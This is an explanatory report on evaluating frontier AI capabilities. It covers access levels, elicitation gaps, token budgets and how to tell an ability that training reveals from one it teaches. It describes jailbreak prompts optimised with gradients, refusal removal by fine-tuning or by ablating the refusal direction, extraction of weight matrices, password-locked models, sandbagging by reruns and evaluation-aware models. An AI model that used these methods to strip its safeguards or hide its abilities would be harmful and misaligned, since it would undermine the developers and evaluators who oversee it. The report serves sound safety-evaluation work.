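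A prompt can change only in whole tokens, such as from "explain" to "describe", with nothing in between. Embeddings are lists of numbers, so an evaluator who can supply them directly can change them by tiny amounts and keep the changes that bring the model closer to the desired answer. A computer can repeat this thousands of times and find inputs that no human would think of and no sequence of words would produce.

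Failing to elicit a capability with a thorough search over input embeddings is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than failing with text prompts. Every text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so the search covers everything a user could type and much more. The search can still get stuck and miss an input that works, so a failure doesn't prove that no such input exists.

A success is harder to judge, because twenty adjustable embeddings of 4,096 numbers each contain 81,920 numbers, which may be enough to hold the answers to a short test. The evaluator should therefore optimise the embeddings on some questions and test the model on others. Even a real success may be irrelevant to a hosted model, whose users can send only text, but the evaluator can look for a text prompt that has the same effect. If the adversary has the weights, the result is directly relevant, because that adversary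 can feed in embeddings too.

An API could let evaluators supply embeddings without showing them the model's own, by accepting ordinary text plus a few adjustable embeddings. If evaluators could look up the embedding of any token, they could copy the model's whole embedding table by asking for each token in turn, and some models use the same table as their last layer.

### Activations and gradients

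Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. A gradient shows how much a chosen score, such as the log-probability of a correct answer, would change with a slight change in each of the numbers used to compute it. Evaluators can use the gradient to work out which way to adjust the embeddings, instead of running many queries to find out by trial and error.

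Gradients also improve the search for text prompts, because they indicate which token to replace next. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so people and software that search for natural-sounding prompts rarely find them. They still matter because ordinary users can copy and paste them. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising prompts on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Someone without access to a model's gradients can therefore sometimes use another model's gradients to find attacks that work on it.

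An evaluator with access to activations can look for knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations. If a probe can tell correct laboratory steps from incorrect ones while the model answers at random, the model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. But a probe can overstate the model's knowledge, because it is trained on labelled examples and might learn the distinction from them. Apollo Research cites a test in which Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being evaluated. The model stated this suspicion in its reasoning 0.8% of the time, while probes and related tools found signs of unstated suspicion 6.5% of the time.

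An evaluator who can change a model's activations can often adjust a trait such as caution directly. This involves finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to the trait, called a steering vector, and adding or subtracting it while the model is running. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists steering vectors among the techniques that outside evaluators could use. Steering lets the evaluator see what the model does when it is less cautious, without having to search for a prompt that has the same effect. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way because a model's inner layers represent broader concepts than individual words.

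Too strong a push can make the model incoherent, which hides its abilities, or make it behave in ways it never would in use. A cautious evaluator would try several strengths and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

This access also removes the limit that Khilar describes. If an API returns both the inputs and outputs of a layer's matrix, an attacker can solve for the matrix with basic algebra. Solving for a matrix with 4,096 columns requires 4,096 independent inputs. Developers can reduce the risk by returning a finished result, such as a probe's output, instead of the activations.

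### Fine-tuning through an interface

A fine-tuning service lets an evaluator train the model without seeing its weights. This is the most direct way to find out whether the model can do the tasks it refuses, because training on a small number of harmful examples can remove most refusals.

What evaluators can do with a fine-tuning service depends heavily on the training methods it offers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for succeeding and may bring out skills that nobody has written examples of. Under some proposals, evaluators could also choose the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They could then, for instance, train a model to stop refusing requests while penalising any other change in its behaviour.

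Fine-tuning reduces undershoot more directly than the options above, but it also risks overshoot more than any of them because the evaluator changes the model itself. Charnock and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper bound on the model's ability. This seems right only if the evaluator trains the model at least as well as an adversary would and the training doesn't teach the ability it is meant to reveal.

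Evaluators can no longer count on public services for fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026. Existing customers can't start new training runs after 6 January 2027, though their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Future tests of OpenAI's models will therefore not need to account for customers who fine-tune them to cause harm, but outside evaluators who want to fine-tune the models will need a special arrangement.

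The security risk comes mainly from what the evaluator produces. A harmful fine-tuned model may stay on the company's servers, where someone with the right password could use it. The training set and any tricks for getting past the screening could also help attackers if they leaked.

### Full weights

With a copy of the weights, an evaluator can do everything described so far without rate limits or screening. The developer can't see the test questions, so it can't train on them, and it can't change the model during the test. Another team can also repeat the test years later.

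Evaluators can get most of the technical benefit of white-box access without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever they like on the model through an API but can't take the weights away. In their comparison, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. An API that flexible is hard to build, and evaluators have to trust the company to run the right model and not to look at their questions.

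The most ambitious use of the weights is to work out how the model computes its answers. Casper and colleagues argue that this could provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist, which no finite number of queries can do without further assumptions. Researchers have worked out how networks do some simple tasks, but doing this for an entire large model remains an open problem. For now, evaluators mainly need the weights so they can train the model without restrictions and work independently of the developer.

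The risk is that the weights leak, which the company couldn't undo. This risk doesn't arise for open-weight models, so the evaluator's limits are money, hardware and skill.

### Documents about training and internal tests

The developer's documents can help evaluators avoid rating a model's abilities too low or too high. If evaluators know which topics the developer removed from the training data, they can tell where an ability may be missing and what an attacker would have to restore. If they know which texts the developer kept, they can check whether the model saw the test questions in training, in which case a high score may reflect only memorization. The developer's code and training settings save time because, as Casper and colleagues note, finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months. An evaluator who chooses poor settings may underestimate the model's abilities even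 with full access to its weights.

A company's internal test results help outside evaluators judge their own. If the company got a much higher score on the same task, the evaluators probably missed something. Companies can share very different amounts of detail about these results. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI told METR its findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. A statement like this would catch a large error, but a full report with transcripts would also show METR how OpenAI had elicited its results and how many attempts it had made.

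Documents can't replace access to the model. For example, a complete list of the training data won't reliably reveal a backdoor. Documents also contain trade secrets, details of dangerous tests and descriptions of weak safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally pass on what they have learned. Casper and colleagues suggest that the companies' own employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

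### What "grey-box" means

Evaluators often summarise all this as black-box, grey-box or white-box access, but the main taxonomies disagree about what these labels include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of whole companies and describes the access each would typically involve. The table compares these levels with the taxonomies by Casper and colleagues and by Charnock and colleagues, which classify access to the model itself.

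| What the evaluator can do | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read raw reasoning | Not placed | Black-box | Black-box at the lowest level, grey-box in the glossary |
| See logits | Grey-box (sampling probabilities) | Grey-box, or white-box if "full" | Black-box at the lowest level, grey-box in the glossary |
| See some activations | Grey-box | Grey-box | "Model internals", no colour |
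| Use gradients | De facto white-box or white-box | White-box | "Model internals", no colour |
| Fine-tune on own data | De facto white-box or white-box | Grey-box | A separate type, no colour |
| Fine-tune with own loss | Not separated from other fine-tuning | White-box | Same type as other fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning is the hardest to assign to a level of access. Casper and colleagues allow it only at the two deepest levels, and give OpenAI's old fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of an algorithm that uses a model's parameters through an API. Fine-tuning the same model on unscreened data would be grey-box under Charnock and colleagues' table, but their written definition of white-box access also includes the ability to fine-tune. Tlaie and Farrell call fine-tuning "light-grey-box".

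Fine-tuning access can reasonably be classed as either deep or shallow. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which is the deepest kind of intervention, but the evaluator sees none of the internals and can only query the resulting model. Casper and colleagues sort access mainly by what evaluators can do, so they class fine-tuning as deep. Charnock and colleagues give more weight to what evaluators can see and what might leak, and by that standard a basic fine-tuning service is fairly shallow.

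"Grey-box" access varies enough to change how a test result should be interpreted. One evaluator may have had the top five log-probabilities and no way around the model's refusals, while another may have retrained the model on thousands of harmful examples. If the model fails the second test, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability, but a success needs more checking for overshoot.

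Having one kind of access doesn't guarantee having another. A fine-tuning customer may have no log-probabilities, and someone who downloads open weights may know nothing about the training data. Evaluators should therefore list what they could do, including the limits. For example, they might write that they had a helpful-only version with the filters off, the top 20 log-probabilities for generated tokens, and supervised fine-tuning on up to 5,000 unscreened examples, but no activations or training documents.

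## How much a weak test misses

Two evaluators with the same access can get very different scores if one writes better prompts, builds better software or lets the model work for longer. Researchers have measured this elicitation gap in several ways and found anything from almost no difference to a sevenfold difference in the length of task a model can do. The size of the gap depends on the kind of task, the model's previous training, and the computing power the first test allowed.

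### Better training and better software

In March 2024 METR published an early measurement using GPT-4. Its agents attempted 195 tasks, such as repairing servers, building small web services and answering hard science questions, with up to 500,000 tokens for each. GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. With the same simple agent software, OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's extra training improved performance about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

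METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve the performance of a model already competently trained as an agent.

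The study could overstate how much a weak test misses. METR kept some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed on a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% may be too low. The study could also understate how much a weak test misses, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and because dangerous tasks may leave more room for easy gains, since OpenAI had less reason to train for them.

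In 2023, Davidson and colleagues instead measured such gains by the extra training compute needed to produce the same improvement. They estimated that some enhancements were equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. By that measure, an evaluator who leaves out a good enhancement is testing a much weaker model than the one an attacker will use.

Simple methods can still make a large difference with recent models. In June 2026 researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for a smaller model's poems, to please a hidden judge whose taste it could learn only from a limited number of ratings. In one prompt, they told the agent that high scores were possible and gave it general advice on how to search. They also used a scaffold that, whenever the agent tried to submit, replaced it with a fresh one and a summary of the work so far. Together these changes roughly doubled the score at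 every limit on ratings. Simply ordering the agent to keep working helped much less, and in 13 of 15 such runs it declared that it had run out of ideas. Writing poems for a hidden judge is very different from developing weapons or hacking, though, and a real attacker may not know that the task can be done, as the agent did from its prompt.

Specialised software doesn't always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares METR's default scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. Neither product seemed to do better, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, even though one of METR's scaffolds does little more than let the model act, look at the result and act again.

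### Larger token budgets

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens in 2024, so a larger budget would not have helped them. Larger budgets now do help on hacking tasks. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much higher limits. AISI's was 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Models from November 2025 onwards gained more than older ones. The average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

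A low token limit mainly hides success on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most worrying. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks the best current models could do with 80% reliability from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. AISI also found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, which agents have to attack in many steps, with no sign of levelling off.

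Larger token budgets help less in other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five public benchmarks, with far more tokens than published tests usually allow. When a model ran short of space in its context window, the software summarised its earlier work so it could continue. The table gives the average gain over results at the usual budget, or at the top of the usual range where there is one.

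| Benchmark | Usual tokens | Tokens allowed | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

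Larger budgets helped little on the two software benchmarks, partly because their usual budgets are already large. A budget 625 times larger also helped little on HealthBench, perhaps because models had no way to check their answers. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Some of these gains came from repeated answers. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the run as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 points to the first-answer score when the software reported whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it didn't. Both figures are too high for someone who, unlike a hacker, can't check answers. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

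### Changing the model to predict what prompts will find

Evaluators can also estimate the gap by altering the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results of such tampering predict the success of prompts that nobody has found yet. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and applied eight unlearning methods, which train a model to lose a chosen body of knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. Including one public model, they had 65 versions to test. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the weights or activations.

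On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So if a serious fine-tuning attempt fails to recover an ability, prompts will probably fail too.

An evaluator can learn little about prompt attacks from a tampering attack that succeeds. The model version that best combined lost knowledge with intact general ability scored 26% on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gets 25%. The best prompt attack raised this to 28% and the best tampering attack to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. The 66% figure is the relevant one for someone who downloads the weights, but it may be nearly 40 points too high for a user of a hosted model, unless somebody finds a much better prompt.

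The results also come from one small model that had the knowledge before Che and colleagues suppressed it. On the original model, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Fine-tuning seems to be a good way to undo suppression, but it doesn't replace work on prompts and tools.

Most open models have refusal training instead of unlearning, and refusals hide more dangerous capability as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes. One method was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. Another was editing the weights so that the model could no longer represent the activation direction associated with refusal. They then multiplied the share of dangerous requests each model answered by its accuracy on multiple-choice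 questions about related science.

Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones answered up to 95%. The modification barely changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. If both of these models answered 5% of requests before modification and 95% after, the product of response rate and accuracy would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The two models look about equally harmless when tested with their refusals on.

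The product is a crude measure, because a model that never refused and guessed every biology answer would still score about 0.25. Removing refusals by fine-tuning lowered scores on harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, while editing out the refusal direction did almost no damage. An evaluator whose method of removing refusals damages the model could therefore still underestimate its capabilities.

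### Out-of-date academic papers

Relying on published research instead of a new test creates a further gap, because academics often test old models. *Frontier Lag* screened 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. On an index of general capability, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

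The researchers had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, but academics who report dates may also choose models more carefully. Only 21% of full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. The researchers didn't rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a newer model and better elicitation. Still, a paper's finding that "AI" cannot do something dangerous is weak evidence about a model released after the tests.

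### METR's procedure

METR (2024) has published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further effort, without making all of that effort. Evaluators need a development set of tasks for improving the agent and a separate test set for the final score.

1. Give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. If there are several versions, use the one that performs best.
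2. Run the agent on the development set and read the transcripts to find the main causes of failure.
3. Sort the failures into the types in the table and work on the most important ones.
4. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and the team has either dealt with every major type or fixed the top five and seen new ones emerge.
5. Run the test set, correct the failures that the table allows, and leave the rest.
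6. Look for warning signs, and put an older model through the same procedure to check that its score is plausible.
7. Write down why each unsuccessful test run failed, and declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

| Type of failure | Examples | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses; a bug cuts off the instructions; the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of tokens left | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, continue from that point, or count a success |
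| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of earlier information | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Count a failure |
| Tradeoff: an easy fix here may cause trouble elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Find a fix that isn't specific to these tasks, or decide to correct each case by hand | Correct it by hand if the team decided to, otherwise count a failure |

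Evaluators could easily label failures spurious or real to suit themselves, so METR gives criteria for telling them apart. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to notice and correct a spurious failure of behaviour, and the failure should recur in the same direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit, which training can fix, while one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates has poor judgement, which may be a real limit.

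When only a spurious failure stopped a run, counting the run as a success is the riskiest option in the table, because the agent might have failed at a later step. Fixing the problem and letting the agent continue takes more work but avoids overestimating the agent's abilities in this way.

The warning signs cover both kinds of error. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the team has tailored the agent to particular tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, especially if the agent succeeds on hard ones. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming, because a developer could use reruns to lower the score deliberately. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

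METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested experimentally whether the types of failure behave as it expected. Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix still seems better than treating them all alike, because a refusal and a misunderstanding of chemistry are very different evidence about what an attacker could get from the model.

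### When to stop

An evaluator can stop when more effort no longer raises the score much, and when new people can't raise it much either. The first condition applies to computing power as well as to human work. For computing power, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still growing at the token limit:

- Remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

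Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 is treated as weak. Suppose a model scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.2% at 10 million. Its growth is 0.2 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 0.7, so the curve has nearly levelled off. If the second score were 61%, growth would be about 3.3 and the evaluator should raise the token limit. By this standard, all ten models that took AISI's set of separate hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

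The threshold of 1 is strict. It corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. On TerminalBench, which has 86 tasks run five times each, that is one or two extra successes in 430 runs. Evaluators with fewer tasks need more runs of each task or a looser threshold. Otherwise, one lucky run will determine which side of the threshold the result falls on.

A flat curve can also mean that the agent has stopped making new attempts. On four of the five public benchmarks, more than nine in ten runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. More tokens wouldn't have helped those runs, but a different scaffold might have. Evaluators should therefore find out why runs ended before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

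A second limit on spending is the reference adversary's budget. In the protocol accompanying its guidelines, METR (2024) recommends letting an agent spend at least twice what it would cost to have a person do the task. One of its reasons was that agents rarely made good use of much more, which is no longer true for hacking, according to AISI's results. The rule is still generous. For a task that takes an expert 20 hours at, say, $100 an hour, it allows at least $4,000, while the most expensive of AISI's 50-million-token runs cost under $60.

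Irregular has proposed finding where spending becomes inefficient by dividing the cost of all attempts at each budget by the number of successes. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts at $10 each, a success costs $200. The cost per success usually falls at first as the budget grows, because longer runs begin to succeed, and then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for comparing models, but a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay far more for one success.

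METR judges whether enough human effort has gone into an evaluation by whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. If a developer's own team can't elicit much greater capabilities in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The first team may still have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere may later make a hard improvement easy. A second team can check for such a trick. It should work from the tasks and the model before reading the first team's methods, since otherwise it is likely to repeat the same choices.

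Evaluators could combine these checks into a stopping rule and write it down before the first run:

- Stop if the model crosses the danger threshold under conditions the adversary could match, because more effort won't change the answer.
- Otherwise continue until the last doubling of tokens, the last round of improvements and a fresh team's attempt each add less than an amount fixed in advance.
- If time or money runs out first, report the score as a lower bound and publish the curve.

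### From a measured gap to a safety margin

METR's protocol adjusts the score for later improvements before comparing it with the danger threshold. The following example uses invented numbers.

A team measures the length of the hacking tasks, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete half the time. Its threat analysis puts the danger threshold at 16 hours. The new model scores 2 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 3. To estimate future gains, the team uses current methods to retest three older models that it first tested a year ago. Their weights haven't changed, but they can now do tasks 2, 3 and 4 times as long. The team cautiously assumes that attackers will gain a factor of 4 each year. A fresh team has also raised the new model's score by a quarter, so the first team multiplies by another 1.25 to account for attackers who are already better at elicitation.

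- Highest acceptable score = danger threshold ÷ (yearly factor^years × fresh-team factor)

| | Hosted model, next test in six months | Open weights, planning for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for later methods | 4^0.5 = 2 | 4² = 16 |
| Factor for better attackers | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total margin | 2.5 | 20 |
| Highest acceptable score | 6.4 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Decision, using the upper estimate of 3 hours | Below the limit | Above the limit |

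The same test result supports hosting the model but not publishing its weights. If the team used the middle factor of 3 a year, the limit for open weights would rise to about 1.4 hours, but the model would still exceed it. The example uses factors rather than percentage points because a gain in points depends on the starting score, and a model at 95% can't gain another 25 points.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the new model will improve as the old ones did. If AISI had based its margin for extra tokens on GPT-4's behaviour in METR's 2024 study, it would have allowed for almost no gain beyond 500,000 tokens. That margin would have been far too small, because newer models turned out to make productive use of a hundred times as many tokens on hacking tasks.

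The gap can also shrink. On all five public benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used, newer models tended to gain less from splitting their tokens across ten separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly worse that way. Developers train their models on methods that work, so a new model may already do what once required an outside scaffold. If so, adding the gain measured on last year's models to the new model's score would count it twice.

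A margin from one subject may not suit another either, as the contrast between hacking and HealthBench suggests. The best available estimate comes from retesting the most recent similar model on the same kind of task, but even that may be wrong if the new model can use a method that the old one couldn't. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using the largest gap they have seen instead of the average, and by measuring the gap again on the new model as soon as better methods appear.

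## Telling a revealed ability from a taught one

Fine-tuning is the strongest tool evaluators have for closing the elicitation gap. *The Elicitation Game* compared elicitation methods on password-locked models. When the researchers hid a coding ability with a new, more robust method, only fine-tuning restored it. Che and colleagues' results on unlearned biology knowledge also support this conclusion.

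Fine-tuning is also the main source of overshoot, because enough of it can teach a model an ability it never had. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of training a model to behave harmfully only when the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2 could probably learn this, so a newer model's success after the same training is hardly evidence that it already had the ability. Evaluators can reduce the risk of teaching the ability by training on tasks that differ from the test tasks. But the more the tasks differ, the more likely the training is to miss an ability that the model hides only on the test.

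### Why accuracy can't settle it

Suppose two models each score 25% on four-choice virology questions, the same as guessing, and 90% after fine-tuning. One may have known the virology all along but misunderstood the task, while the other may have learned it from the training examples. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is which. Testing on new questions rules out memorised answers, but a model could still have learned general principles from the training set and applied them.

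For isolated facts, evaluators can separate what retraining reveals from what it teaches. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. They chose facts that can't be worked out from one another. For example, learning the dates of other events doesn't help anyone guess whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Any improvement on the untrained facts therefore had to come from knowledge still in the weights, and the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. This method doesn't work for skills, because practising some hacking tasks helps with others.

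### Excess description length

For skills, evaluators can instead measure how much information a model took from its training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among four equally likely options takes two bits.

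The measure uses the model's loss. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, its loss on that question is −log₂ *p* bits. A model that guesses among four options gives the correct one a probability of 25%, so its loss is 2 bits. At a probability of 87%, the loss is 0.2 bits.

- Excess description length = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − *n* × L(θ*)

In the first term, xᵢ is a training question, yᵢ is its correct answer, and θᵢ₋₁ is the set of model weights just before the model learns from that question. The evaluator records the loss ℓ on each question at that moment and adds up the losses over all *n* questions. In the second term, θ* is the final set of weights and L(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. Multiplying this average by *n* makes the two terms comparable.

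An example shows why the difference measures information. Two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. An answer takes fewer bits to send the more probable it is under the model. After each answer, both people train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and later answers take fewer bits. The first term is the total number of bits sent. The second term is the number of bits it would take to send the answers to *n* new questions using the finished model. The difference is the part of the message that made the model better at new questions.

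Only the first pass through the data counts towards the first term, because the receiver already has the answers when training repeats them. Memorisation doesn't add to the result either. If the training answers are random, the model's loss on each new question stays at about 2 bits however long it trains, so the two terms cancel. Training for too long can make the result negative if the model gets worse at new questions.

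### An example with 500 questions

Take two models and 500 four-choice questions, with invented losses. Both models start at 2 bits per question and end at 0.2.

The quick model's loss stays at 2 bits per question for the first five questions and then drops straight to 0.2. Its losses add up to 5 × 2 + 495 × 0.2, or 109 bits. Subtracting 500 × 0.2, or 100 bits, leaves 9 bits absorbed from the data.

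The slow model's loss falls evenly over all 500 questions, so it averages about 1.1 bits per question and totals about 550 bits. Subtracting the same 100 bits leaves about 450.

Nine bits are enough to pick one option out of 512. A model could use them to work out what kind of answer the evaluator wants, but they can't hold much virology, so the quick model probably had the knowledge already. The main alternative is that it learned a shortcut in the questions. If the correct option is usually the longest, a model can learn to choose it from a few examples without knowing any virology. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show how a model improved its predictions.

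A small total can also mean that the model has barely started learning, so evaluators should check how much the model improved and repeat the training with different numbers of examples. The table assumes that shorter runs follow the same loss curves and that longer runs stay at 0.2 bits.

| Training questions | Quick model, total bits | Quick model, bits per question | Slow model, total bits | Slow model, bits per question |
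|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 9 | 0.018 | 450 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.009 | 450 | 0.45 |

The quick model's bits per question only fall, while the slow model's rise at first. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of revealing and an early rise as a sign of teaching. They explain the rise by imagining a task made up of many separate concepts, each of which the model must see at least once. With 100 equally common concepts, the bits per question would peak at about 179 questions. After that, most new questions would repeat a concept the model had already learned.

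They also argue that a single label can give a model more information about a task than the label contains. This is impossible on average, but a particular label can provide many bits if the model assigned it a low probability. If eight rules seem equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule and has a loss of 3 bits.

Ordinary training choices can distort the result. Most training updates the model only after a batch of examples. With batches of 64, the quick model would go through 64 questions before its first update, and the measure would come to about 115 bits instead of 9. A learning rate that is too low inflates the measure too, so evaluators need small batches, well-chosen settings and the same training method for every model they compare. They should also score only the answer, because otherwise the measure mixes the bits for learning the answer format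 with those for learning the subject. The test questions should concentrate on the dangerous skill, because if only 1% require it, learning it will barely change the average loss.

### How little training can be enough

Experiments support the distinction, at least on fairly short tasks. *Bits That Count* tested it on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, among other tasks. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. In a further experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication. A task that had shown the signs of teaching then began to show those of revealing, and the information threshold fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

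Training may need to change only a tiny part of the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could produce up to half the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters produced 95% of it.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the model must have had nearly all of the ability already. Part of the gain may not concern mathematics, because the starting score may partly reflect how they posed the questions. They also list a result from another team's set-up, in which the same model scored 88.2%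 before this training.

### The free-energy account

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish revealed abilities from taught ones by what a model can do before training. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Making those behaviours more common is elicitation, and adding new behaviours to the set is creation.

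Their argument borrows a formula from physics, where a system's free energy balances low energy against disorder. In their version, responses that earn a high reward, or closely match the training examples, have low energy. Training balances low energy against staying close to the original model, and a number called β sets how much staying close matters. For reinforcement learning, the ideal result is:

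- New probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Since the formula multiplies the old probability, it can only amplify responses that the model already gives occasionally, though the increase can be very large. Suppose a model solves a task in 1 of 1,000 attempts, a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 96%. In a test with one attempt per task, the ability would seem new, but an evaluator who took several thousand samples before training would almost certainly have seen it.

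Li and Liu describe four situations:

| Situation | Before training | What makes the behaviour reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Basin | The model already does it regularly | Light training that stabilises it |
| Tail | It appears only in a large number of samples | Finding and rewarding the rare successes |
| Barrier | It requires a chain of unlikely steps | Search, tools, or rewards for intermediate steps |
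| Unsupported | The model can't produce it | New data, more pretraining or a different design |

This account applies to reinforcement learning, search and tools, which excess description length doesn't yet cover, but it is less precise. Li and Liu ran no experiments and offer no single way to measure accessible support. They also acknowledge that language models give some probability to almost every sequence of tokens, so one can determine which behaviours count as accessible only by setting a budget. A solution too rare to matter to most users may therefore be accessible to a hacker who can check attempts automatically.

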